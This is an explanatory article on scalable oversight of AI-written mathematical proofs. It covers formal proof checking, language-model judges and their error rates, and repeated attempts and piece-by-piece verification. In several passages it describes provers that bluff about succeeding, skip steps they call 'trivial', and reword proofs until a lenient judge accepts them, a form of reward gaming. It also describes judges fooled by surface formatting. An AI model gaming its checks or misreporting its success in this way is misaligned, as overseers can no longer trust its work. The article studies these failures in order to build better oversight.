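# Scalable oversight of AI mathematics through automated proof checking

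## Why AI-written proofs are hard to oversee

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given assumptions the reader already accepts. Until recently, people wrote almost all proofs and other people checked them. AI systems now also write many proofs, including proofs of hard problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 notice from the company behind ChatGPT, describes an internal model that resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems within a month of starting training. A person checking such a proof may know less of the relevant mathematics than the system that wrote it, and the system can produce another hundred pages while the person reads the first ten. Automated proof checking hands most of that reading to machines, but it is difficult to do this and still give people good reason to believe the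 verdict.

### Written proofs and formal proofs

Take a small theorem: the sum of two odd numbers is even. A textbook would prove it in two sentences.

> Let m and n be odd, so that m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1 for some whole numbers a and b. Then m + n = 2(a + b + 1), which is even.

This is a written proof, in ordinary mathematical prose of the kind that fills journals. It leaves things out on purpose, and the reader fills them in. With the steps made explicit, the same argument looks like this:

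1. m is odd and n is odd. (Assumption.)
2. There is a whole number a with m = 2a + 1. (Line 1 and the definition of "odd".)
3. There is a whole number b with n = 2b + 1. (Line 1 and the definition of "odd".)
4. m + n = (2a + 1) + (2b + 1). (Lines 2 and 3.)
5. (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). (Laws of arithmetic.)
6. m + n = 2(a + b + 1). (Lines 4 and 5.)
7. a + b + 1 is a whole number. (Sums of whole numbers are whole.)
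8. m + n is even. (Lines 6 and 7 and the definition of "even".)

Even this is too coarse for a machine, since line 5 combines several separate laws for regrouping and factoring. A formal proof writes out every step. The mathematician David Hilbert defined the idea exactly about a century ago. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition: a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. The definition doesn't refer to insight or meaning, so an ordinary computer program, called a proof checker, can go down the list and accept or reject it. Most AI-written formal proofs are now in Lean, a computer language for mathematics with its own checker.

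The extra detail helps catch small mistakes. Suppose the prose version used one letter twice by mistake, writing m = 2a + 1 and n = 2a + 1, so that m + n = 4a + 2, which is even. The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but the argument now covers only the case where m and n are equal. Anyone who trusts it could also conclude that two odd numbers never add up to a multiple of 4, which is false because 1 + 3 = 4. A tired reader could easily miss the repeated letter, but a proof checker would reject the line that reuses it.

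### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise work it could not do, or could not fully check, unaided. The term first had a more modest meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for cases where the overseer can judge the work but lacks the time to inspect all of it. The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so they use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on the quicker check may learn to hide the mess.

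Two years later, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) considered tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, where one person cannot take in enough to judge the work at all. Their proposal, iterated amplification, has a person break a hard question into easier ones, give those to copies of the current AI model, and combine the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers and becomes a better assistant, so the person can take on harder questions. They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded program standing in for the person. The model learned to solve these problems, but they acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems in the same way.

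Researchers still quote the definition of scalable oversight in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which describes supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The paper also develops a way to experiment before such systems exist, known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. In a first trial, which used existing answer keys in place of experts, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was very small, with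 100 questions and five people per task, and the researchers excluded one of the five in each group for doing too well without help.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these oversight protocols in production. The closest example is arguably in mathematics, where developers have begun to use one model's judgments of another model's proofs to train the model that wrote them. They adopted this method because the easier way of training had reached its limits.

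### Right answers from bad reasoning

The easier way to train a model in mathematics was to ignore its reasoning and check only its final answer. A developer gives the model a problem with a known numerical answer, compares the last number in its solution with the answer key, and rewards a match. This works very well on problems of this kind. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports that such training took language models within a year from poor results to near the ceiling on AIME and HMMT, two competitions that grade final answers.

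A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it are valid. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and writes on the next line that x = 73, which happens to be correct. If reward depends only on the final answer, this solution receives the same reward as a flawless one. Human evaluators who read olympiad solutions in full for *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found fallacious steps behind correct answers often enough to conclude that scoring only the answer grossly overestimates a model's reasoning. Two recurring faults were arguing from a single example and finding a solution by trial and error.

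A reader also couldn't rely on the models to report their failures. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models tested in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) almost always claimed success. One of the better ones, o3-mini, often called a step "trivial" and skipped it when the whole proof depended on it. Newer models write far better proofs, but the reward still has the same blind spot.

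Comparing final answers does not work for theorems, because the problem already states the conclusion. Every attempt to "prove that there are infinitely many primes" ends with the same line, whether or not the proof is sound. Even an attempt that quietly assumes the conclusion ends that way, and *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) documents this failure, among others, in that year's reasoning models. To reward good proofs, developers need a person or a program to read them.

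### What depends on the check

Reviewers already struggled to check proofs written by people. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees check only the most important results line by line. For the rest, experienced mathematicians rely on what Klowden and Tao call smell, an early impression of whether an argument is the sort that works. This has worked tolerably well because people with poor mathematical judgment tend to write proofs with visible faults. It works much less well for language models, because their training pushes them to produce text that looks like a correct proof. A polished AI argument can rest on an elementary mistake, such as treating all odd numbers as prime.

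AI-written proofs are also hard to oversee because there are so many of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once, 162 of them with machine-checked proofs in Lean. The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complain in *The Industrialization of Noise* that writing an argument no longer takes any effort, while the attention needed to check one is as scarce as ever. Their tone is polemical, but the imbalance they describe is hard to dispute.

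Even a single proof can be hard for capable readers to check. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems for a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders. Checking went better for Ernest Ryu, a specialist in optimization theory, who used ChatGPT in late 2025 to work on a problem from 1983. The model kept giving him wrong proofs with useful beginnings. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He reached a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and could do so because the problem was in his own field.

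Logically, one invalid step is enough to invalidate a proof of any length, but in practice mathematicians repair most of their mistakes. When the startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages, into formal proofs, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they were minor and correctable. Some errors are more serious. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger sorted 656 preprints from before August 2026 by the counterexamples found in them. About 36 percent had none, and about 6 percent had a central claim that needed reworking. Klowden and Tao explain that repairs often succeed because a proof with a clear strategy, modelled on earlier arguments that worked, will usually survive a misplaced sign. By the same reasoning,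 readers of a proof with no visible strategy have little reason to expect that an error will affect only one part of it.

A wrong verdict does more harm when it is also used as a training signal. Shao and colleagues trained a judge, a language model that assesses written proofs, and used its score as the reward for the prover, the model that writes them. If such a judge regularly overlooks a certain kind of gap, training rewards the prover for leaving that gap. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, so machine verdicts also shaped the next judge. Spot checks agreed well with expert opinion, but a systematic mistake could still reinforce itself.

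Mathematicians also build on one another's results, so an error in one can spread to others. This is especially dangerous in formal mathematics, because a contradiction implies every statement. DeMillo and Lipton warn that one false statement in a shared library could make anything provable from it. They also hold that a proof nobody can read is not a proof, because a proof's real purpose is to persuade and teach. Many mathematicians will sympathize, but one can accept this point about understanding and still want to know whether the theorem is true.

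### Mathematics as a test of oversight

Whether a proof is valid is a matter of fact, and mathematicians are unusually good at agreeing on it. Klowden and Tao give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, lead to a contradiction. The claim was far outside the mainstream, but when others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, he acknowledged it and withdrew the claim.

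Researchers can test an oversight method on proofs they already know to be valid or invalid, and measure how often it accepts invalid proofs (the false acceptance rate) and rejects valid ones (the false rejection rate). They can't do the same for advice on economic policy without waiting years to see how the economy fares. Labeling the proofs still takes work, because experts have to judge whether each one is valid, and they sometimes make mistakes.

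One objection to studying oversight in mathematics is that it is the easiest case. Christiano and colleagues observed in 2018 that most useful tasks lack an "algorithmic" training signal, one that a program can compute unaided. Formal mathematics has such a signal, which makes it convenient to study, but success there might be weak evidence about supervising an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a laboratory. Written proofs are a partial exception, because no program can determine by fixed rules whether a prose proof is valid, and a judge faces some of the same ambiguity as in other fields.

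### Is checking easier than finding?

Nearly every oversight scheme assumes that checking work takes less skill than producing it. AI researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. They usually support the assumption by analogy with problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits is very hard, but a computer can check two candidates almost instantly by multiplying them. Theorists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP, and most believe, but have not proved, that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check.

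A formal proof in Hilbert's sense is a list of formulas, which a checker works through one by one. Doubling the length of the list makes checking it only a few times more work. But the number of possible lists multiplies with every added line, so searching blindly for a proof soon becomes hopeless.

Proofs written in prose can be hard to check. When an author writes "it is easy to see that", the reader must supply the missing step, and if that step is hard, checking the proof requires finding part of it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) argue that formal proofs are easy to check because every step has a single meaning and the proof comes in self-contained pieces, with stated premises and conclusions, that can be checked one at a time. Most proofs by AI systems, they say, have neither property. They also cite evidence against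 assuming that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Google's Gemini Deep Think performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but reached only 50 percent accuracy when grading olympiad proofs.

Shao and colleagues report that when their prover had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate judge easily found flaws. They think training can fix this, because people can find mistakes in attempts on open problems without a solution to compare against, and several independent readings catch more mistakes than one. This is reasonable, and their results give it some support. Still, one confirmed flaw is enough to reject a proof, while readings that find no flaw only make it more likely that the proof is sound, however many there are.

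### Judging prose or checking code

Developers have pursued two ways of checking AI-written proofs. In one, a judge receives the problem and the written proof and returns a verdict, usually a score with a list of alleged errors. This works on anything a mathematician or a prover can write down, including work in fields that no formal library covers yet. The judge can accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones, so people have to measure how often it does each on similar proofs, and settle the cases where its readings of a proof disagree. They also have to decide how much error is acceptable, since sorting drafts can tolerate more than certifying the solution of a famous problem.

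The alternative is to translate both the theorem and its proof into a language such as Lean and run a proof checker on the result. This used to take too much effort for most work. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that translating a proof took five to ten times as much effort as writing it. That effort has since fallen fast. In September the AI company Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company had cut the time to 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reports.

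Once the checker accepts a formal proof, nobody needs to trust the prover's reasoning, but people still have to trust the checking software and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. It is easy to get the statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in the natural numbers when n is greater than 2. The natural numbers here start at 1, though this is usually left unsaid. If the translation lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the checker will accept a proof that the formal statement is false.

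Neither route shows why a theorem holds or which of several hundred new ones deserve attention. In late October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and the company turned to outside experts to organize groups that would try to understand them.

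## Language models as judges of written proofs

Most of the judges described below are general-purpose language models given written grading instructions, though some developers train models specially for the task. Setting up such a judge is easy, but finding out how far to trust its verdicts is much harder.

### One judgment, step by step

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Contestants must prove that P has a non-real root if, for some k from 1 to n − 1, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient.

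The judge receives this statement and a candidate proof. It may also receive a reference solution, which is a proof that people already know to be correct, and a marking scheme, which sets out what each part of the argument is worth. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a scheme for this problem that divides seven points among four stages:

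1. One point for reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1.
2. Two points for showing that, among the polynomials left after dividing out one root of P, two have a zero coefficient in the same position.
3. Two points for deducing that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row.
4. Two points for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and distinct.

The scheme also sets ceilings. A proof whose fourth stage is flawed can earn at most 5 points, however good the rest is.

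The instructions specify how strictly the judge should apply the scheme and what it should return. The judge then writes an analysis of the proof, followed by a plain verdict, a grade from 0 to 7, or a list of faulty steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used numbered steps. Its judges either labeled each step correct or incorrect, or gave the number of the first faulty step, with −1 meaning "no error". A developer must choose a pass mark to turn a grade into a decision, and a lower mark lets more invalid proofs through.

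The model generates both its analysis and its verdict as text, and the analysis does not necessarily support the verdict. A second run on the same proof can also produce a different verdict. Many developers therefore run the judge several times and take the median grade or the majority verdict.

### Which inputs improve the grades

Ma and colleagues measured how much each input helps. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 competition problems and 435 solutions by three models from 2025, and experts graded every solution from 0 to 7. Given only the problem and the proof, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, missed the experts' grade by 1.68 points on average. Adding a reference solution cut the average error to 1.33 points, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96. For the other five judges, the marking scheme alone worked best. The choice of model mattered more than these aids, and the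 wording of the instructions mattered least.

Without the aids, o3 was too generous to bad proofs, giving an average of 1.7 points too many to those the experts scored from 0 to 2. An overseer's main job is to stop such proofs, so being too generous is a worse error than being too strict.

Some of the improvement may come from the experiment's design, because the judges used the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a freshly generated scheme instead, agreement fell. A shared scheme helps two graders award partial credit in the same way, but it does not necessarily help either of them notice an error. The benefit also looks smaller when judges only decide whether a proof is valid. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that adding a reference solution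 or a scheme did not substantially improve the judging of proofs.

Oversight matters most when an AI system proves an open conjecture, but then there is no reference solution to compare its proof with. There is usually no marking scheme either, because people write the scheme from the reference solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a good scheme without a reference solution as an open problem.

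An October 2026 study by Ospanov and colleagues covers 20 models and 48 solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025. They compared graders using quadratic weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between grades i and j counts as (i − j)². Kappa is 1 minus the total observed disagreement divided by the total expected if the two graders' marks were unrelated, so perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

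Two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. The models' agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best model reached only 0.53. The experts gave the same grade only 58 percent of the time, but they were within one point of each other in 85 percent of cases. The models could be further off in either direction. With both aids and a majority vote over 16 gradings, Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini, did worse with the aids because they often failed to follow the reference solution.

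The test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and the exact figures could shift with another olympiad. But the gap between 0.53 and 0.76 is large, and research mathematics falls under the condition that produced the worse result.

### How often judges accept invalid proofs

For oversight, a judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates matter more than whether its grades are off by a point or two. Some well-known benchmarks don't report these rates directly.

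In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) present IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. They had models sort the solutions into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The models saw only the problem and the solution. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0 percent of the time, while guessing would give about 25 percent. Gemini Deep Think scored 50 percent on the same test. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because mistaking an almost correct proof for a correct one counts as a full error.

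Luong and colleagues also built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro that did receive reference solutions and guidelines. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with those of human experts. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many individual mistakes, so a judge that ranks models well can still be unreliable at deciding whether a particular proof is valid. Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader alongside human checking.

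Hard2Verify tests whether judges can find errors in written solutions. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, and human annotators spent over 500 hours labeling their 1,860 steps. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid items a judge accepts and the share of invalid items it rejects. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores 50 percent.

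GPT-5, the best of 29 judges, had a balanced accuracy of 89.7 percent on whole solutions but only 70.6 percent when it had to name the first faulty step. It evidently rejected some bad proofs for the wrong reason, which would mislead anyone trying to repair them. Weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. Judging by its scores, Llama 3.3 70B caught only about one faulty step in ten.

These results are all for 2025 models, and judges have improved since. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer judges on university mathematics, from analysis to graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems, and 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Seven judges then graded the same proofs. The strongest, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0 percent of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4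 Maverick passed 74.8 percent.

A judge's overall pass rate can hide errors like these. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3 percent of the valid proofs and accepted 39.6 percent of the invalid ones. Because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, it passed 72.2 percent of all the proofs, close to the experts' 67.7 percent.

The errors also varied by field. Several judges were far too lenient in combinatorics, where proofs often have to construct something new. In complex analysis, some were harsher than the experts, who accepted standard steps without explanation. An error rate measured in one branch of mathematics may therefore not hold in another. Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter marking scheme that penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's grades and the experts' hardly changed, falling from 0.69 to 0.67.

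*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as judges of olympiad-level proofs, without reference solutions. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the small and large models came almost entirely from accepting invalid proofs, which the small models did 13.3 percentage points more often on average. False rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

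Unlike Ma and colleagues, Naik and colleagues found that the instructions strongly affected the judges' performance. A strict step-by-step prompt reduced false acceptance to near zero for most models, but mainly because the models rejected almost everything doubtful, including many valid proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 percentage points. The results may differ partly because Ma and colleagues varied the instructions only for judges that already had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which made them less dependent on the instructions.

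Naik and colleagues also combined eight prompts into 12 calls to the same model and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, about the level of the larger models.

### What judges miss

Naik and colleagues read cases in which judges had passed flawed proofs and found two recurring patterns. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty argument and agreed with it. At other times it identified a missing justification, made one up, and passed the proof as if the prover had supplied it. One of their prompts makes use of the second pattern by instructing the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was nontrivial.

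Judges can also respond to how a proof looks. Mahdavi and colleagues showed how easily a test can reward this by writing a rule that involves no mathematics. It marks a proof correct only if the proof contains a line of dashes and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. On a 2025 collection of proofs graded by people, the rule was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote the better proofs often separated sections with dashes. A judge could pick up the same cues and score well without following the argument.

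Gonzalez and colleagues found that, as judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more typeset mathematics, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16) and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. They warn that an AI system without a reliable way to check its own proofs will "optimize for persuasive mistakes".

In the most telling test, a small one from November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, write 24 proofs for each of the two hardest problems they could find in the 2025 USAMO, numbers 5 and 6. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5, a considerably stronger model, judged seven of them to be correct. Every proof it accepted was therefore wrong, even though its accuracy of 41 out of 48, or 85.4 percent (the paper prints 87.2), would be respectable on most benchmarks.

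Giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare with did not solve the problem, and neither did taking the majority of five judgments. If GPT-5 had a 15 percent chance of passing an invalid proof on each reading, and the readings were independent, a majority of five would pass fewer than 3 percent of such proofs, or one or two out of 48. Since voting did not fix the problem, GPT-5 must have made many of the same mistakes each time it read the same proof.

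### Research problems and expert referees

Olympiad problems have known answers and short solutions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) started First Proof to see how AI systems handle questions from actual research. This is the challenge for which OpenAI withdrew its confidence in one of its answers. In February they published *First Proof*, which contains ten questions from their own work. They had solved all ten but kept the solutions off the internet so that no system could look them up. They did not grade the answers formally. They explain that a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert has to assess each attempt.

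The second round, in June, had proper grading. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new problems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic programs built on publicly available models. The systems produced 39 solutions. The organizers recruited 30 specialists as referees, and at least two of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee saw no need to check the correction and was confident that any mathematician in the field could make it.

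Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. One, about a randomly perturbed heat equation, received a correct proof that took a different route from the human solvers' proof and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest step, either remarking that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. Naik and colleagues studied judges that fill gaps on the prover's behalf, and such judges are least useful when the gaps are in the hardest places, as they were here. The three academic programs had tried to check their citations automatically, but many bad ones still got through.

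Google tried the approach on a larger scale with open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues worked through 700 conjectures listed as open in an online database. An AI system first screened the answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and human experts then evaluated what remained. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the researchers counted 13 conjectures as settled. Five of the solutions seemed new, and for the other eight the system had found a solution already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of open problems solved autonomously at four.

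The eight old solutions illustrate why someone still has to check whether a valid proof is new, even when a judge makes no mistakes. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, including number 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team.

### When valid proofs are rare

If 700 attempts lead to about five new solutions, fewer than 1% succeed. A judge's usefulness depends heavily on this success rate, but benchmarks with many valid proofs tend not to reflect how low it is.

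Let p be the share of valid proofs among those the judge receives, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Out of N proofs, the judge accepts N × p × (1 − r) valid ones and N × (1 − p) × a invalid ones. Suppose a human reviewer then reads everything the judge accepted. Dividing the total by the number of valid proofs gives the number the reviewer must read to find one valid proof:

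1 + (1 − p) × a / (p × (1 − r))

Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate of 15 percent, about what GPT-5 showed in the November 2025 test, and a false rejection rate of 10 percent. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are valid, the judge accepts 90 of them and 135 of the 900 invalid ones, so the reviewer reads 225 proofs to find 90, or 2.5 for each valid proof. If only 10 of the 1,000 are valid, a judge with the same error rates accepts 9 of them and, on average, 148.5 invalid ones. About 94 percent of the accepted proofs are then wrong, and the reviewer has to read 17.5 proofs for each valid one.

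| Share of valid proofs | Proofs read per valid one, no judge | With 15% false acceptance | With 1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 17.5 | 2.1 |

(The false rejection rate is 10 percent in both columns with a judge.)

A mediocre judge is still useful because it cuts the number of proofs people must read from 100 to 17.5, though it rejects one valid proof in ten. Checking the remaining proofs still requires considerable expertise, and First Proof needed 30 specialists for 39 solutions.

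The formula also shows that when 1 percent of the proofs are valid, halving the false acceptance rate reduces the reviewer's load much more than halving the false rejection rate. The first lowers the load from 17.5 to about 9, and the second only to 16.6. At the 38 percent false acceptance rate that Gonzalez and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 Pro, the load would be about 43.

Mahdavi and colleagues observed this effect when they tried several prompts on a small Qwen model, using recent competition proofs, few of which were valid. With a general prompt, the model accepted practically every valid proof, but only 18 percent of the proofs it accepted were valid. A reviewer would have to read between five and six accepted proofs, on average, to find each valid one. With the strict step-by-step prompt, 58 percent of the accepted proofs were valid, so the reviewer would read fewer than two for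 each valid one, but the model rejected 13 percent of the valid proofs.

Nobody knows p in advance, and the formula treats it as unrelated to the error rates, though they are probably linked. Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that a judge does badly on problems it could not solve itself, and provers also rarely succeed on hard problems. For famous open problems, 17.5 may therefore be too optimistic. A safer approach is to have experts grade a random sample of the accepted proofs and count how many are valid.

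### The effect of repeated attempts

Provers seldom stop at one attempt. A developer can ask for 20 proofs, or 2,000, and keep whichever one the judge likes best.

Using a judge to choose among several proofs often helps. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, then used their judge, which had marking schemes and reference solutions, to pick one per problem. Human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points out of 7. The best proof for each problem averaged 4.62, and the proofs chosen by a simpler judge that only answered "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. Mahdavi and colleagues add that only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof among the 16. For the other 15, a judge could at best choose the least flawed proof.

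If none of a prover's attempts is valid, each additional attempt only gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong proof. Suppose a prover makes 20 attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and the judge accepts each invalid proof with a probability of 15 percent, independently of the others. The chance that the judge rejects all 20 is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent, so there is about a 96 percent chance that it accepts at least one. Even if it accepted only 1 percent of invalid proofs, that chance would be about 18 percent.

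Real errors are not independent. The same prover writes all 20 attempts and is likely to try the same idea and go wrong at the same step, and the same judge reads them all. In the extreme case, every attempt contains the same mistake and the judge either always notices it or never does, so the chance of accepting a wrong proof stays at 15 percent however many attempts there are. Most real cases lie between 15 and 96 percent, and the figure will differ from problem to problem.

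That makes a false acceptance less likely on any one problem, but it also weakens the usual defense, which is to reread the proof. Rereading removes only the mistakes that vary from one reading to the next, and GPT-5's mistakes remained after a vote of five readings. Using judges from different developers might help more, if they make different mistakes. But Mahdavi and colleagues found that choosing among proofs by averaging several judges' scores generally worked no better than using the best single judge.

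The calculation also assumes that the prover learns nothing between attempts, which is not true of many systems. Aletheia, the Google agent behind the Erdős results, writes a proof, checks it and revises it. Revision can repair a real gap, but it can also leave the gap in place and reword the passage until the judge accepts the proof. After enough rounds, any remaining error is one that this judge tends to miss.

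## Checking a proof piece by piece

A judge that misses an error every time it reads a whole proof might still catch it when asked about the paragraph that contains it. Several research groups have therefore tried to replace the single verdict on a proof with separate verdicts on its parts.

Checking a long proof in one go is hard because the judge has to keep track of every definition and assumption, and notice if page 12 relies on a slightly stronger statement than the one proved on page 3. Language models tend to get worse at such tasks as their input grows, an effect called context rot. To check a single lemma, a judge needs only the lemma's assumptions, its claim, and the paragraph meant to prove it. If a weak judge does these small checks well, it could oversee a proof that it couldn't reliably check as a whole.

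### Rejecting a proof on one reported error

The simplest way to split a proof is by length. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, have a model check the whole proof, then concentrate on each half, then on each quarter. The process stops after any round that finds an error, and three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. A proof with an obvious mistake therefore needs only one check, and only proofs that look sound are read closely.

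A single reported error is enough to reject the proof, a rule Huang and colleagues call pessimistic verification. It rejects a proof even if only one reading finds the gap, whereas a majority vote would accept it. But a single false alarm is also enough to reject a correct proof.

Suppose that on each reading a judge accepts 40 percent of invalid proofs and rejects 5 percent of valid ones, and that the readings are independent. If a proof must pass all k readings, the judge accepts an invalid proof with probability 0.4ᵏ and rejects a valid one with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

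| Readings | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 33.7% |

In practice, readings share many mistakes, so both rates usually change less than this. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check 300 olympiad proofs, up to seven checks per proof reduced the false acceptance rate from about 32 to 16 percent and raised the false rejection rate from 8 to 14 percent.

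That trade suits someone who mainly wants to keep bad proofs out, but not someone looking for a rare valid proof among thousands of attempts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested the rule with 16 readings of each whole proof and allowed it to reject at most 5 percent of the valid ones. They tried two judges on three sets of proofs, and only one of the six combinations reliably stayed within the limit.

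Some of the "false" rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that human graders had passed and GPT-5-mini had rejected. In 10, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in six it had found a minor problem, and in four its objection was nonsense. Nie and colleagues rechecked the 42 solutions listed as valid in Hard2Verify, the competition benchmark with hand-labeled steps, and decided that five were not. One of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and assumed that every cut runs all the way across. Cutting a square in half horizontally, and then cutting only the bottom half vertically, gives a counterexample.

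Weaker judges did much worse under the same scrutiny. Of 20 such rejections by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. Asking a weak judge more often therefore produces many more bad objections, which then have to be filtered out.

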